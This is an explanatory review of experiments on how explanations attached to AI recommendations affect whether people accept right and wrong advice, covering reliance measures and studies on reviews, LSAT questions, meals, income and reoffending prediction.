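# Explanations that raise acceptance of AI advice whether it is right or wrong

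## Explained advice and how reliance on it is measured

Many AI systems recommend an answer and leave the final decision to a person. Some also display an explanation, which is information presented as the reason for the recommendation. Experiments have repeatedly found that people are more likely to agree with a recommendation when it comes with an explanation, even if the recommendation is wrong. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether it counts as a mistake.

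In a typical experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked online workers whether book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. For each review, the screen showed a recommendation from an AI named Marvin and its confidence score. Marvin wrongly recommended "positive" for one negative review, with a confidence of 62.7%, and the screen highlighted the review's most positive sentence. Because the confidence was low, this version of the screen also highlighted the most negative sentence; a simpler version highlighted only the evidence for Marvin's answer. Workers learned whether they were correct immediately after answering.

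Highlighted words are the usual explanation for text. For data in tables, designers more often show feature weights, which are numbers for how strongly each input pushed the model towards its answer. Example-based explanations show similar cases with known answers, and counterfactual explanations state what would have to be different for the answer to change. Other systems give their reasons in prose. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to write the explanations, with a prompt that supplied the verdict on a review ("genuine" or "deceptive") and asked for reasons in under 50 words. A confidence score alone does not count as an explanation because it gives a likelihood but no reason.

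Designers hoped that explanations would help people spot wrong answers. In one example from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the AI listed avocados and bacon as main ingredients of a plate that held apples and beets. Anyone who compares the list with the plate can easily see that the AI's verdict on the fat content rests on an error. Bansal and colleagues also hoped that explanations would reveal mistakes, but in their experiments explanations raised acceptance whether or not the recommendation was correct.

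### The four outcomes

A person accepts a recommendation when their final answer matches it and rejects it otherwise. Since the recommendation may be right or wrong, every decision falls into one of four cases.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

In a yes-or-no task, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation necessarily gives the right answer. Bansal and colleagues also used law school admission questions with four possible answers, where a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

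Complementary performance is a property of the team over many decisions. It exists when

team accuracy > max(person's accuracy alone, AI's accuracy alone).

If a person alone is right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, a team that is right 73% of the time does better than the person but worse than the AI. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, report that researchers have rarely observed complementary performance, in which the team outperforms both. They trace the potential for it to differences in what the person and the AI know, and in what each can do with the same information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an image model has only the scan. If both made errors on exactly the same cases, neither could correct the other.

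### Advice at once or after a first answer

In the concurrent procedure, the task, the recommendation and the explanation appear together, and the person answers once. Experimenters can count how often people accept right and wrong advice and compare groups with and without explanations, but they cannot tell what a given person would have answered alone. For example, someone who agrees with the AI that a review is fake may have followed its advice or thought so anyway.

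The sequential procedure collects a first answer before it reveals the advice, which makes switching visible. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it with 200 participants, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive. Participants first read the plain text and answered. They then saw the AI's prediction, with highlighted words for about half of the participants, and could revise. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can say whether such a person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

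- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always relied appropriately would score 1 on each. In the hotel-review experiment, highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. So the highlights reduced underreliance without a detectable rise in overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations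 did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single rate of agreement with the AI would not have separated this benefit from the harm.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgment before the AI's output arrives, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. Answering first also makes people think, and Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided best when they had to do so. Sequential studies may therefore understate how readily people accept wrong advice in ordinary use. The size of this distortion is uncertain. An experiment on predicting re-arrest originally found no clear difference in accuracy between asking for a first answer and not asking, but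 *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the experiment and questions that conclusion.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which compares how far the person moved with how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

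Suppose someone values a house at $300,000, the AI recommends $400,000, and the person settles on $340,000. The weight of advice is 40,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it fully scores 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because it uses absolute values, it would also give 0.4 if the person moved away from the advice to $260,000. A high weight does not by itself show good judgment. If the house sells for $330,000, a weight of 0.3 would have been ideal, but if it sells for $400,000, the person moved much too little.

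### Accepting often and accepting well

Two people can accept an AI's recommendations equally often and still differ greatly in discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. For example, Anna and Ben might each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on 70 of them, and each accept 70 of its recommendations.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy |
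|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 90% |
| Ben | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58% |

Ben accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, so he is no better than chance at telling them apart. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that with this AI and this rate of acceptance, accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

Now suppose that an explanation persuades Ben to accept 90% of everything. For a person without discrimination, the expected accuracy in a yes-or-no task is

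accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p),

where A is the share of recommendations the person accepts and p is the AI's accuracy. Ben's accuracy rises from 58% to 66%, although he is no better at spotting errors than before. Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, this kind of gain is available to anyone who defers more, up to the AI's own accuracy and no further.

Equal gains in accuracy can come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues work through a case in which an AI is right 70% of the time, and people initially accept 50% of its recommendations and make the right decision 50% of the time. One explanation leads them to accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct recommendations. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

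Guo and colleagues measure how much each kind of error lowers performance. They imagine an ideal chooser who knows, for every case, whether the person's first answer or the AI's is the better bet. They then limit this chooser to the participants' actual rate of acceptance. The resulting drop in the chooser's performance is the loss from accepting too often or too seldom, and the remaining gap between the limited chooser and the participants is the loss from poor discrimination. They applied the method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Participants had accepted more advice than was ideal, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting on the wrong questions, which implies that a general warning to trust the AI less would have recovered only a small part of the loss. The ideal chooser in the main calculation knows more than any real person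 could, so the result probably overstates what better discrimination could achieve, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusions.

A measure of "appropriate reliance" can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as better error detection.

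### Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than tracking what they do with its advice, but their trust in the system as a whole doesn't always determine whether they accept a particular recommendation. A person short of time may accept advice they do not trust, and a confident person may overrule a system they generally respect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated only moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in it. Trust questionnaires can also miss changes in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants switched to correct advice more often with highlights, by nine percentage points, but their average trust was almost the same with highlights (4.40 out of 7) as without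 them (4.45).

Another shortcut is the proxy task, in which people look at an explanation and guess what the model will decide. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from such a task carry over to real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

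In the proxy task, 183 participants saw the true fat content of meals and predicted the AI's verdict. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanations used example meals or ingredient lists, but they trusted the AI slightly more with example meals (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% preferred that version. In the real task, 102 participants judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 received recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. This time, participants who saw explanations trusted the AI more with ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred that version. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with example meals. When the AI was right, their accuracy was about the same with both.

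A designer who chose by trust in the real task would therefore have picked the explanation that led users to accept more of the AI's errors. Accuracy in the proxy task would not have revealed the problem either, because it was the same for both explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that differences in attention explain the mismatch. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's verdict, but they can judge a meal while barely glancing at the explanation. In a small follow-up, 11 people thought aloud during the real task, which presumably made them attend more closely. Eight of them preferred the example meals, as most participants in the proxy task had, which fits the attention account. The researchers repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. Their comparison between explained and unexplained advice is weaker, since only 19 people received advice without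 explanations. Accuracy was 74% with explanations, 68% without them, and 46% for people working alone. Even with explanations, people did not beat the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

### What experimenters measure now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. In 20, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and only 8 underreliance. Twenty also collected ratings, most often of confidence or trust. The field as a whole is probably less careful than these figures suggest, because the review excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

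Even these studies define "overreliance" differently. They disagree on how to classify a person who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. Ten follow what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and count this as overreliance, because the person accepted wrong advice. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and exclude it, because the advice didn't change the answer. The other two classify cases by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed, and count this one as "detrimental reliance". The same behaviour can therefore produce different published rates of overreliance, so comparing studies requires first checking what each one counted.

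The 22 studies also cover a narrow range of users and tasks. Twenty tested lay people, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most research on these measures uses classification tasks with one known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no single right answer, and a partly correct draft or plan does not fit a table of four outcomes.

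## Early accuracy gains from deferring to a more accurate model

Until about 2020, several studies reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. The models in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people they advised, so anything that made people agree with the model more often would tend to raise their accuracy, even if they learned nothing from the explanation.

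### Detecting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the deceptive ones came from paid writers who had only imagined a stay. A simple model that adds up a weight for each word classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 workers, who practised on three reviews, judged 20 more and earned a bonus for every right answer.

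| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the AI's answer raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, a large effect. But the accuracy statement raised accuracy about as much, even though it didn't explain any particular verdict.

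Lai and Tan also showed some workers the heatmap without the AI's answer. These workers did only slightly better than workers who had no help. Even that small gain may have come from the practice reviews. One worker described looking for the word "my" because it had been common in a deceptive practice review.

Another group saw the AI's answer with randomly chosen words highlighted. They accepted 73.4% of the recommendations, compared with 78.7% for people who saw the real heatmap. Both groups accepted more than people who saw the answer alone. Lai and Tan conclude from the difference that people drew some useful information from the real weights, but sensible-looking highlights may simply be more persuasive.

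Workers were not very sensitive to the content of the accuracy statement either. When the statement falsely put the AI's accuracy at 50%, no better than a coin toss, they still accepted more recommendations than workers who saw no statement. Spelling out that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance by about ten percentage points and removed this increase.

### What extra switching does to accuracy

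A short calculation shows how much accuracy people can gain by deferring blindly. Suppose they first answer alone and then see the AI's answers. Let

- b be the share of cases where both are right,
- x the share where only the AI is right, and
- y the share where only the person is right.

In the remaining cases both are wrong. The AI's accuracy is b + x and the person's is b + y, so

AI accuracy − human accuracy = (b + x) − (b + y) = x − y.

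Now suppose people switch to the AI's answer in an extra share d of all disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. They correct d × x of the cases and spoil d × y of them. Nothing changes where both are wrong, because a person who switches there only swaps one wrong answer for another. Therefore

change in accuracy = d × x − d × y = d × (AI accuracy − human accuracy).

For example, suppose a person alone gets 60 of 100 questions right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 50, only the AI on 30, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. If the person switches to the AI's answer on a random half of the 40 disagreements, they can expect to correct 15 answers and make 5 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 10 is half of the 20-point gap between the person and the AI.

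In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was 87.0% accurate and unaided workers were 51.1% accurate, a gap of 35.9 points. The group shown the accuracy statement scored 23.5 points more than unaided workers, which is about 65% of the gap. Workers would have got the same score by blindly switching to the AI's answer in 65% of disagreements. The equivalent switching rate is 30% for workers shown only the AI's answer and 60% for those also shown a heatmap, so adding the heatmap raised accuracy as much as blindly switching in another 30% of disagreements would have. These rates are inferred from the scores, since the workers saw the advice at once and gave no first answers from which to measure switching.

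When people and the AI are equally accurate, blind switching gains nothing on average. Bansal and colleagues matched the two in their experiments to remove this source of improvement. If the AI is less accurate than the person, blind switching makes decisions worse.

### Which team scores came from explanations

Bansal and colleagues compiled a table comparing the accuracy of the person, the AI and the team in earlier studies. It includes two studies already described here, Lai and Tan's and the meal-photograph experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. It also includes *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), a follow-up on hotel reviews, and *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), a study of income prediction. The last two columns below are additions to the original table.

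| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Blind switching that gives the team's score | Did the team see explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews, Lai and Tan | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% of disagreements | No, an accuracy statement |
| Deceptive reviews, Lai and colleagues | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% | Yes, with other aids |
| Income, Zhang and colleagues | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% | Unclear |
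| Nutrition, Buçinca and colleagues | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% | Yes |

In every row, and on the table's other tasks, the AI alone did better than the team. For house prices, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for the team and $200,000 for the model. When a paper reported several experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose the one in which people and the AI performed most similarly, so their selection did not exaggerate the AI's lead.

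The table is weaker evidence about explanations themselves. According to its caption, explanations improve team accuracy, but the 74.6% in the first row comes from workers who saw no explanation. The best score with an explanation in that study was 72.5%, far below the AI's 87%.

In the follow-up study, Lai and colleagues first taught workers how the model identifies deceptive reviews, using guidelines and worked examples. Workers who then saw important words highlighted in one colour were not detectably more accurate than workers without highlights. Highlighting did raise accuracy when words that suggest deception were red and words that suggest honesty were green. Adding the AI's answer, the guidelines and an accuracy statement to the coloured highlights brought no further reliable gain. Workers may have learned to use the evidence, but the colours also give away much of the AI's answer,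 because a reader who sees mostly red words can guess the verdict. For that reason, Lai and Tan had not shown which verdict each word supported in their explanation-only conditions.

The income study found no detectable benefit from explanations, but Zhang and colleagues tested them on only nine people, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. They answered first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. The nine people given explanations also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction, and team accuracy was, if anything, lower. The figures of 65% for people and 75% for the AI come from a separate experiment with 72 participants, which tested confidence scores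 and included no explanations. The 73% for the team appears to come from a graph that covers conditions with and without explanations.

The confidence scores in that study led people to switch to the AI's answer more often when it was likely to be right, but the combined accuracy of people and AI did not improve. People were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so their own answers were no improvement even when the AI's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, people already agreed with it most of the time.

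Only the nutrition row shows a team that was more accurate with explanations than without, and the group without them was very small. Blind deference could produce every team score in the table, but the scores don't prove it happened, because people who can partly tell good advice from bad can produce the same ones. In the nutrition study, for example, someone who switched in 97% of disagreements would have caught almost none of the AI's errors. Participants caught about half of them with ingredient lists and more with example meals, but they also rejected about a fifth of the AI's correct recommendations, which nearly cancelled out the gain.

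### Separating the quantity of reliance from its quality

To find out which of these happened, one needs to know how often people accepted the advice as well as how accurate they were. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a framework for yes-or-no tasks that separates the two. The quantity of reliance is the share of recommendations that people accept. Its quality, Q, is where their accuracy lies between the worst and the best result possible at that rate of acceptance:

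Q = (actual accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) ÷ (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy).

Lai and Tan report enough to calculate this for the heatmap group. The AI was right on 87% of reviews, and workers accepted 78.7% of its recommendations and rejected 21.3%. In the worst case, every rejection would hit a correct recommendation, and accuracy would be 87 − 21.3 = 65.7%. In the best case, the rejections would cover all of the AI's errors, which made up 13% of the reviews, and the remaining 8.3% would be correct recommendations. Accuracy would then be 91.7%. The workers' actual accuracy was 72.5%, so

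Q = (72.5 − 65.7) ÷ (91.7 − 65.7) = 0.26.

Guessing would not produce a Q of 0.5 here. People who accepted 78.7% of the advice at random would be right 0.787 × 87 + 0.213 × 13 = 71.2% of the time, which corresponds to a Q of 0.21. Only about 1.3 points of the workers' accuracy therefore came from telling right advice from wrong.

The same three percentages also reveal how often workers made each kind of decision. Adding the team's accuracy, the rate of acceptance and the AI's accuracy counts accepted correct recommendations three times and everything else once. Hence

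right advice accepted = (team accuracy + acceptance + AI accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2 = (72.5 + 78.7 + 87.0 − 100) ÷ 2 = 69.1%.

The other shares follow by subtraction. Out of 100 recommendations, the heatmap group accepted about 69 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and rejected 18 right ones and 3 wrong ones. The group therefore accepted 79% of the right recommendations and 74% of the wrong ones.

Lai and Tan's own analysis supports this interpretation. Workers accepted right advice more often than wrong advice in all five conditions that showed the AI's answer. The difference was statistically significant with the accuracy statement and, oddly, with the random heatmap, but not with the real heatmap. Zhang and colleagues likewise read the results as a rise in acceptance whether or not the AI was right.

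Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data with their ideal chooser. Always following the AI would have outperformed the workers in every condition they examined. The ideal chooser did only slightly better than always following the AI, because the workers' judgments added so little to the AI's. The task therefore left almost no room for complementary performance, however good the explanations were.

Guo and colleagues found that workers shown the heatmap and workers shown the accuracy statement had similar losses from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely, but those shown the statement were better at telling when to accept it. They suggest that the statement, unlike the heatmap, gave people information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. But the statement was the same for every review, so it could not have shown which of the AI's answers were wrong.

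### When a person must make the decision

It is reasonable to count deference as a benefit. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a computer-generated risk score should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. They also argue that a government should not be able to block information automatically because a model classifies it as false. Where a person must make the decision, relying on the AI alone, with its 87% accuracy, is not an option. The relevant comparison is between 61.9% accuracy without a heatmap and 72.5% with one, or about 11 fewer mistakes per 100 reviews. Avoiding those mistakes benefits the people they would have affected, whether or not anyone understood the highlights.

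Lai and Tan add that a heatmap achieves this with less pressure than an explicit claim of high accuracy, and so leaves people more control over the decision. This is doubtful, since workers in their study accepted the AI's answers about as often with the heatmap as with the claim. If the aim is to have people defer to a better model, an honest statement of its accuracy is enough, and it also gives them a reason to defer.

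The benefit also depends on why a person is involved. The law may require a human decision so that someone is accountable, and a person who defers to the AI can still be accountable. But if the person's job is to catch the AI's errors, the heatmap group did it badly, correcting about 3 of every 13 errors and overturning 18 of every 87 correct answers.

The gain lasts only as long as the AI remains more accurate than its users. Suppose the AI were right on just 40% of a new kind of review, while people alone were still right on 51%. Blindly switching to the AI's answer in an extra 30% of disagreements, which had raised accuracy by more than ten points, would then lower it by about three.

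## Experiments where the AI was about as accurate as its users

If explanations improve accuracy mainly by making people defer to a more accurate model, the gain should disappear when the model is no more accurate than its users. Bansal and colleagues designed experiments to test this case with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for book reviews, and the rest answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge.

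### Matching the AI to its users

The researchers first measured how well people did alone and then chose items on which the AI had a similar score.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Number of AI errors | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Each condition had about 100 people, and everyone in a task saw the same items. One group worked alone. A second group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. The remaining groups saw the answer, the confidence score and one of three kinds of explanation:

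- Top answer: evidence for the AI's answer only.
- Top two answers: evidence for the AI's answer and for its second choice.
- Adaptive: evidence for the top answer when the AI was confident, and for the top two when it was not.

This was a stricter test than comparing explanations with a recommendation alone. People could already see from the confidence score when the AI was likely to be wrong, so an explanation had to add something beyond the score.

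For the reviews, an algorithm called LIME estimated which words had contributed most to the AI's answer, and the screen highlighted them. An extra adaptive group saw highlights that one of the researchers had picked by hand, as an upper limit on the quality of highlights. The team found no automated method that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher wrote them all. For correct answers, the researcher condensed the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most. The book had no explanations for wrong answers, so the researcher wrote an argument for each in the same style. LSAT participants who received wrong advice therefore read an argument for it that resembled the explanation for a right answer.

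The pay scheme discouraged participants from copying the AI. Those working on reviews earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 84% and missed both bonuses. This incentive against copying was weaker on the LSAT, where the extra bonuses came at 30%, 50% and 85% correct, so someone who copied the AI would have missed only the highest. In all three tasks, participants learned after each item whether they were right.

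### Accuracy with and without explanations

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its top answer reached 88%. The difference between the last two groups was not significant (p = 0.24). Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from about 2.5 points worse to about half a point better. The experiment therefore rules out any sizeable benefit on these reviews.

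Blind switching to the AI could have raised the beer participants' accuracy from 82% to 84% at most. They did better than that, so they must have told some right recommendations from wrong ones. The confidence score alone could have let them do this, because the 25 reviews on which the AI was most confident contained only one of its eight errors. Someone who accepted those 25 recommendations would get 24 right. If they ignored the AI on the other 25 and got 82% right, they would total 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. This matches the participants' actual score, though that may be a coincidence, since people may find the low-confidence reviews harder than average. But a simple rule like this leaves little room for an explanation to improve accuracy.

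Results were similar on the other two tasks. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT, compared with working alone. Adding an explanation of the top answer made no detectable difference to accuracy on either task (p = 0.22 and p = 0.64). Explaining two answers was no better or worse than explaining one, and the researcher's highlights did not detectably outperform the algorithm's. Every group that had the AI's help, including those without explanations, achieved complementary performance.

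### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

An explanation can leave overall accuracy unchanged and still have large effects on particular decisions. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each review task, so

change in overall accuracy = 0.84 × change when the AI is right + 0.16 × change when the AI is wrong.

If an explanation made people two points more accurate when the AI was right, it would lower their overall accuracy only if it made them more than 10.5 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

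Bansal and colleagues therefore split the results by whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the top answer were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A pilot study with 150 workers, which used beer reviews and a simpler model, had the same pattern. The paper's best-known conclusion, that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the AI is correct, is based on these results. On book reviews, however, explaining the top answer made people five points more accurate when the AI was wrong.

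The paper gives stronger evidence that explanations added little or no accuracy than that they increased overreliance. The researchers report significance tests for overall accuracy, comparing explanations with confidence alone and the kinds of explanation with each other. They report none for the split between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, which readers have to take from a graph. The split also depends on very few AI errors. A difference of five percentage points on the eight errors in the book reviews is 0.4 of a review per person. Recruiting more people would not fix this, because everyone saw the same errors, and one or two unusually persuasive highlights could produce much of the pattern.

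Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. Most people working alone correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong, so participants may have noticed its errors and learned to rely on it less. This fits a sample of participants' comments, in which 30% of those on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. However, Bansal and colleagues also report that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which should have made them harder to catch. The reason for the exception is still unclear.

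### What adaptive explanations changed

In the pilot study, explaining both answers reduced the harm when the AI was wrong, but people did better with a single explanation when the AI was right. Adaptive explanations were meant to combine both advantages. For the reviews, the researchers set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so that participants saw evidence for both answers on half the items.

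As intended, when the AI's confidence was low, people with adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people who saw an explanation of only the top answer. These agreement rates also come from a graph without significance tests. But accuracy with adaptive explanations was not detectably different from accuracy with confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

The AI's accuracy on the low-confidence reviews helps to explain why. In each review task, it was right on 18 of these 25 reviews, so someone who rejected every recommendation would get only seven right. Extra doubt therefore helps only if people can direct it at the seven errors, and seeing evidence for both answers apparently did not help them enough with that. The 25 high-confidence reviews contained one error, and there the adaptive version showed evidence only for the AI's answer. A lower threshold might have worked better,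 because it would have reserved the second set of highlights for the most doubtful recommendations, but Bansal and colleagues left that for later work.

### How participants said they used the AI

After the task, participants described how they had used the AI, and the researchers classified 409 of the answers. Most people reported neither copying the AI nor ignoring it. A quarter made their own decision first and then used the AI as a check. Others started from its recommendation, which was more common on the reviews than on the LSAT. The LSAT screen showed the advice in a separate panel, while the highlights in the reviews were in the text people had to read.

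Of the participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them. Only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, which is the use designers usually have in mind. One of them had noticed that the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points and had become cautious about its advice. More people (9%) said the explanations helped them skim. Skimming could increase overreliance, because someone who reads only the most positive sentence of a negative review has little reason to disagree when the AI labels the review "positive". These percentages are probably too low, because the question was open-ended and people may have left things out.

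Participants mentioned confidence scores in 22% of the answers, and those who saw explanations did so about as often as those who did not. Some participants had a fixed cutoff, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they distrusted the AI. Others reported following the AI whenever they could not decide for themselves.

Participants liked the best explanations even though these did not make them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's adaptive highlights rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence. The gap was 16 points on book reviews and 18 on the LSAT.

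### Predicting income and reoffending

Zhang and colleagues also wanted an AI about as accurate as its users, but they came less close. In their experiment with explanations, people alone were right 63% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was right on 84% of ordinary cases, and the researchers narrowed the gap by including more cases on which the AI was unsure.

Their accuracy result agrees with that of Bansal and colleagues, but their acceptance result does not. People who saw a chart of the AI's reasons switched to its answer no more often than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.66), and less often than people who saw a confidence score. The study had only nine people per group, so it is weak evidence about acceptance, and it provides no evidence of an increase. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) nevertheless cites it among studies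 showing that explanations can increase overreliance.

In principle, the chart could have shown users when the AI was unsure, because the bars for and against a high income then nearly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning did not add up the bars and instead looked at whether the main reasons made sense. Marital status was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked equally sensible whether the AI was confident or close to guessing.

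*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger study, with 300 online workers. Half predicted incomes from census data, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants judged 50 cases with no AI, with the AI's answer, or with the answer and a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's prediction. Participants saw no confidence score, so the study also tested whether explanations help people who lack one.

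On the reoffending task, the AI was only slightly more accurate than its users (69.2% against 63.7%), and accuracy did not differ detectably between the three conditions. On the income task, the AI was right 83.9% of the time, and people who saw its answer did better than people who worked alone, as one would expect if they deferred to a more accurate model. Adding the rule did not detectably improve accuracy further (p = 0.28).

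Alufaisan and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the AI more often when its advice came with an explanation, but found no evidence of this. Participants accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, and explanations did not detectably change that difference either. This is the clearest conflict with Bansal and colleagues' conclusion about acceptance. However, the study had only 50 people per group and individual scores varied widely, so it could have missed a change of two or three points in accuracy. The rules also did not detectably slow people down, so they may have had little influence because people barely read them.

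Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI. On the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people who saw no explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who saw them. If explanations had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that explanations held back the people most able to improve on the AI.

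In the published version of the paper, Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive, like the meal photographs in Buçinca and colleagues' study. The experiments on beer and book reviews count against this idea, because reviews are easy to understand and explanations still did not make people more accurate.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

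In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) examined whether people use explanations better when they know something about the subject. They had 782 people predict reoffending and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending. Each person judged 32 cases, answering once before seeing the AI's prediction and once after. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: the importance of each feature, the contribution of each feature to the prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

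Wang and Yin tested whether each kind of explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when they should. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these goals. On the reoffending task, feature contributions achieved more of them than the other kinds, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the AI when they should.

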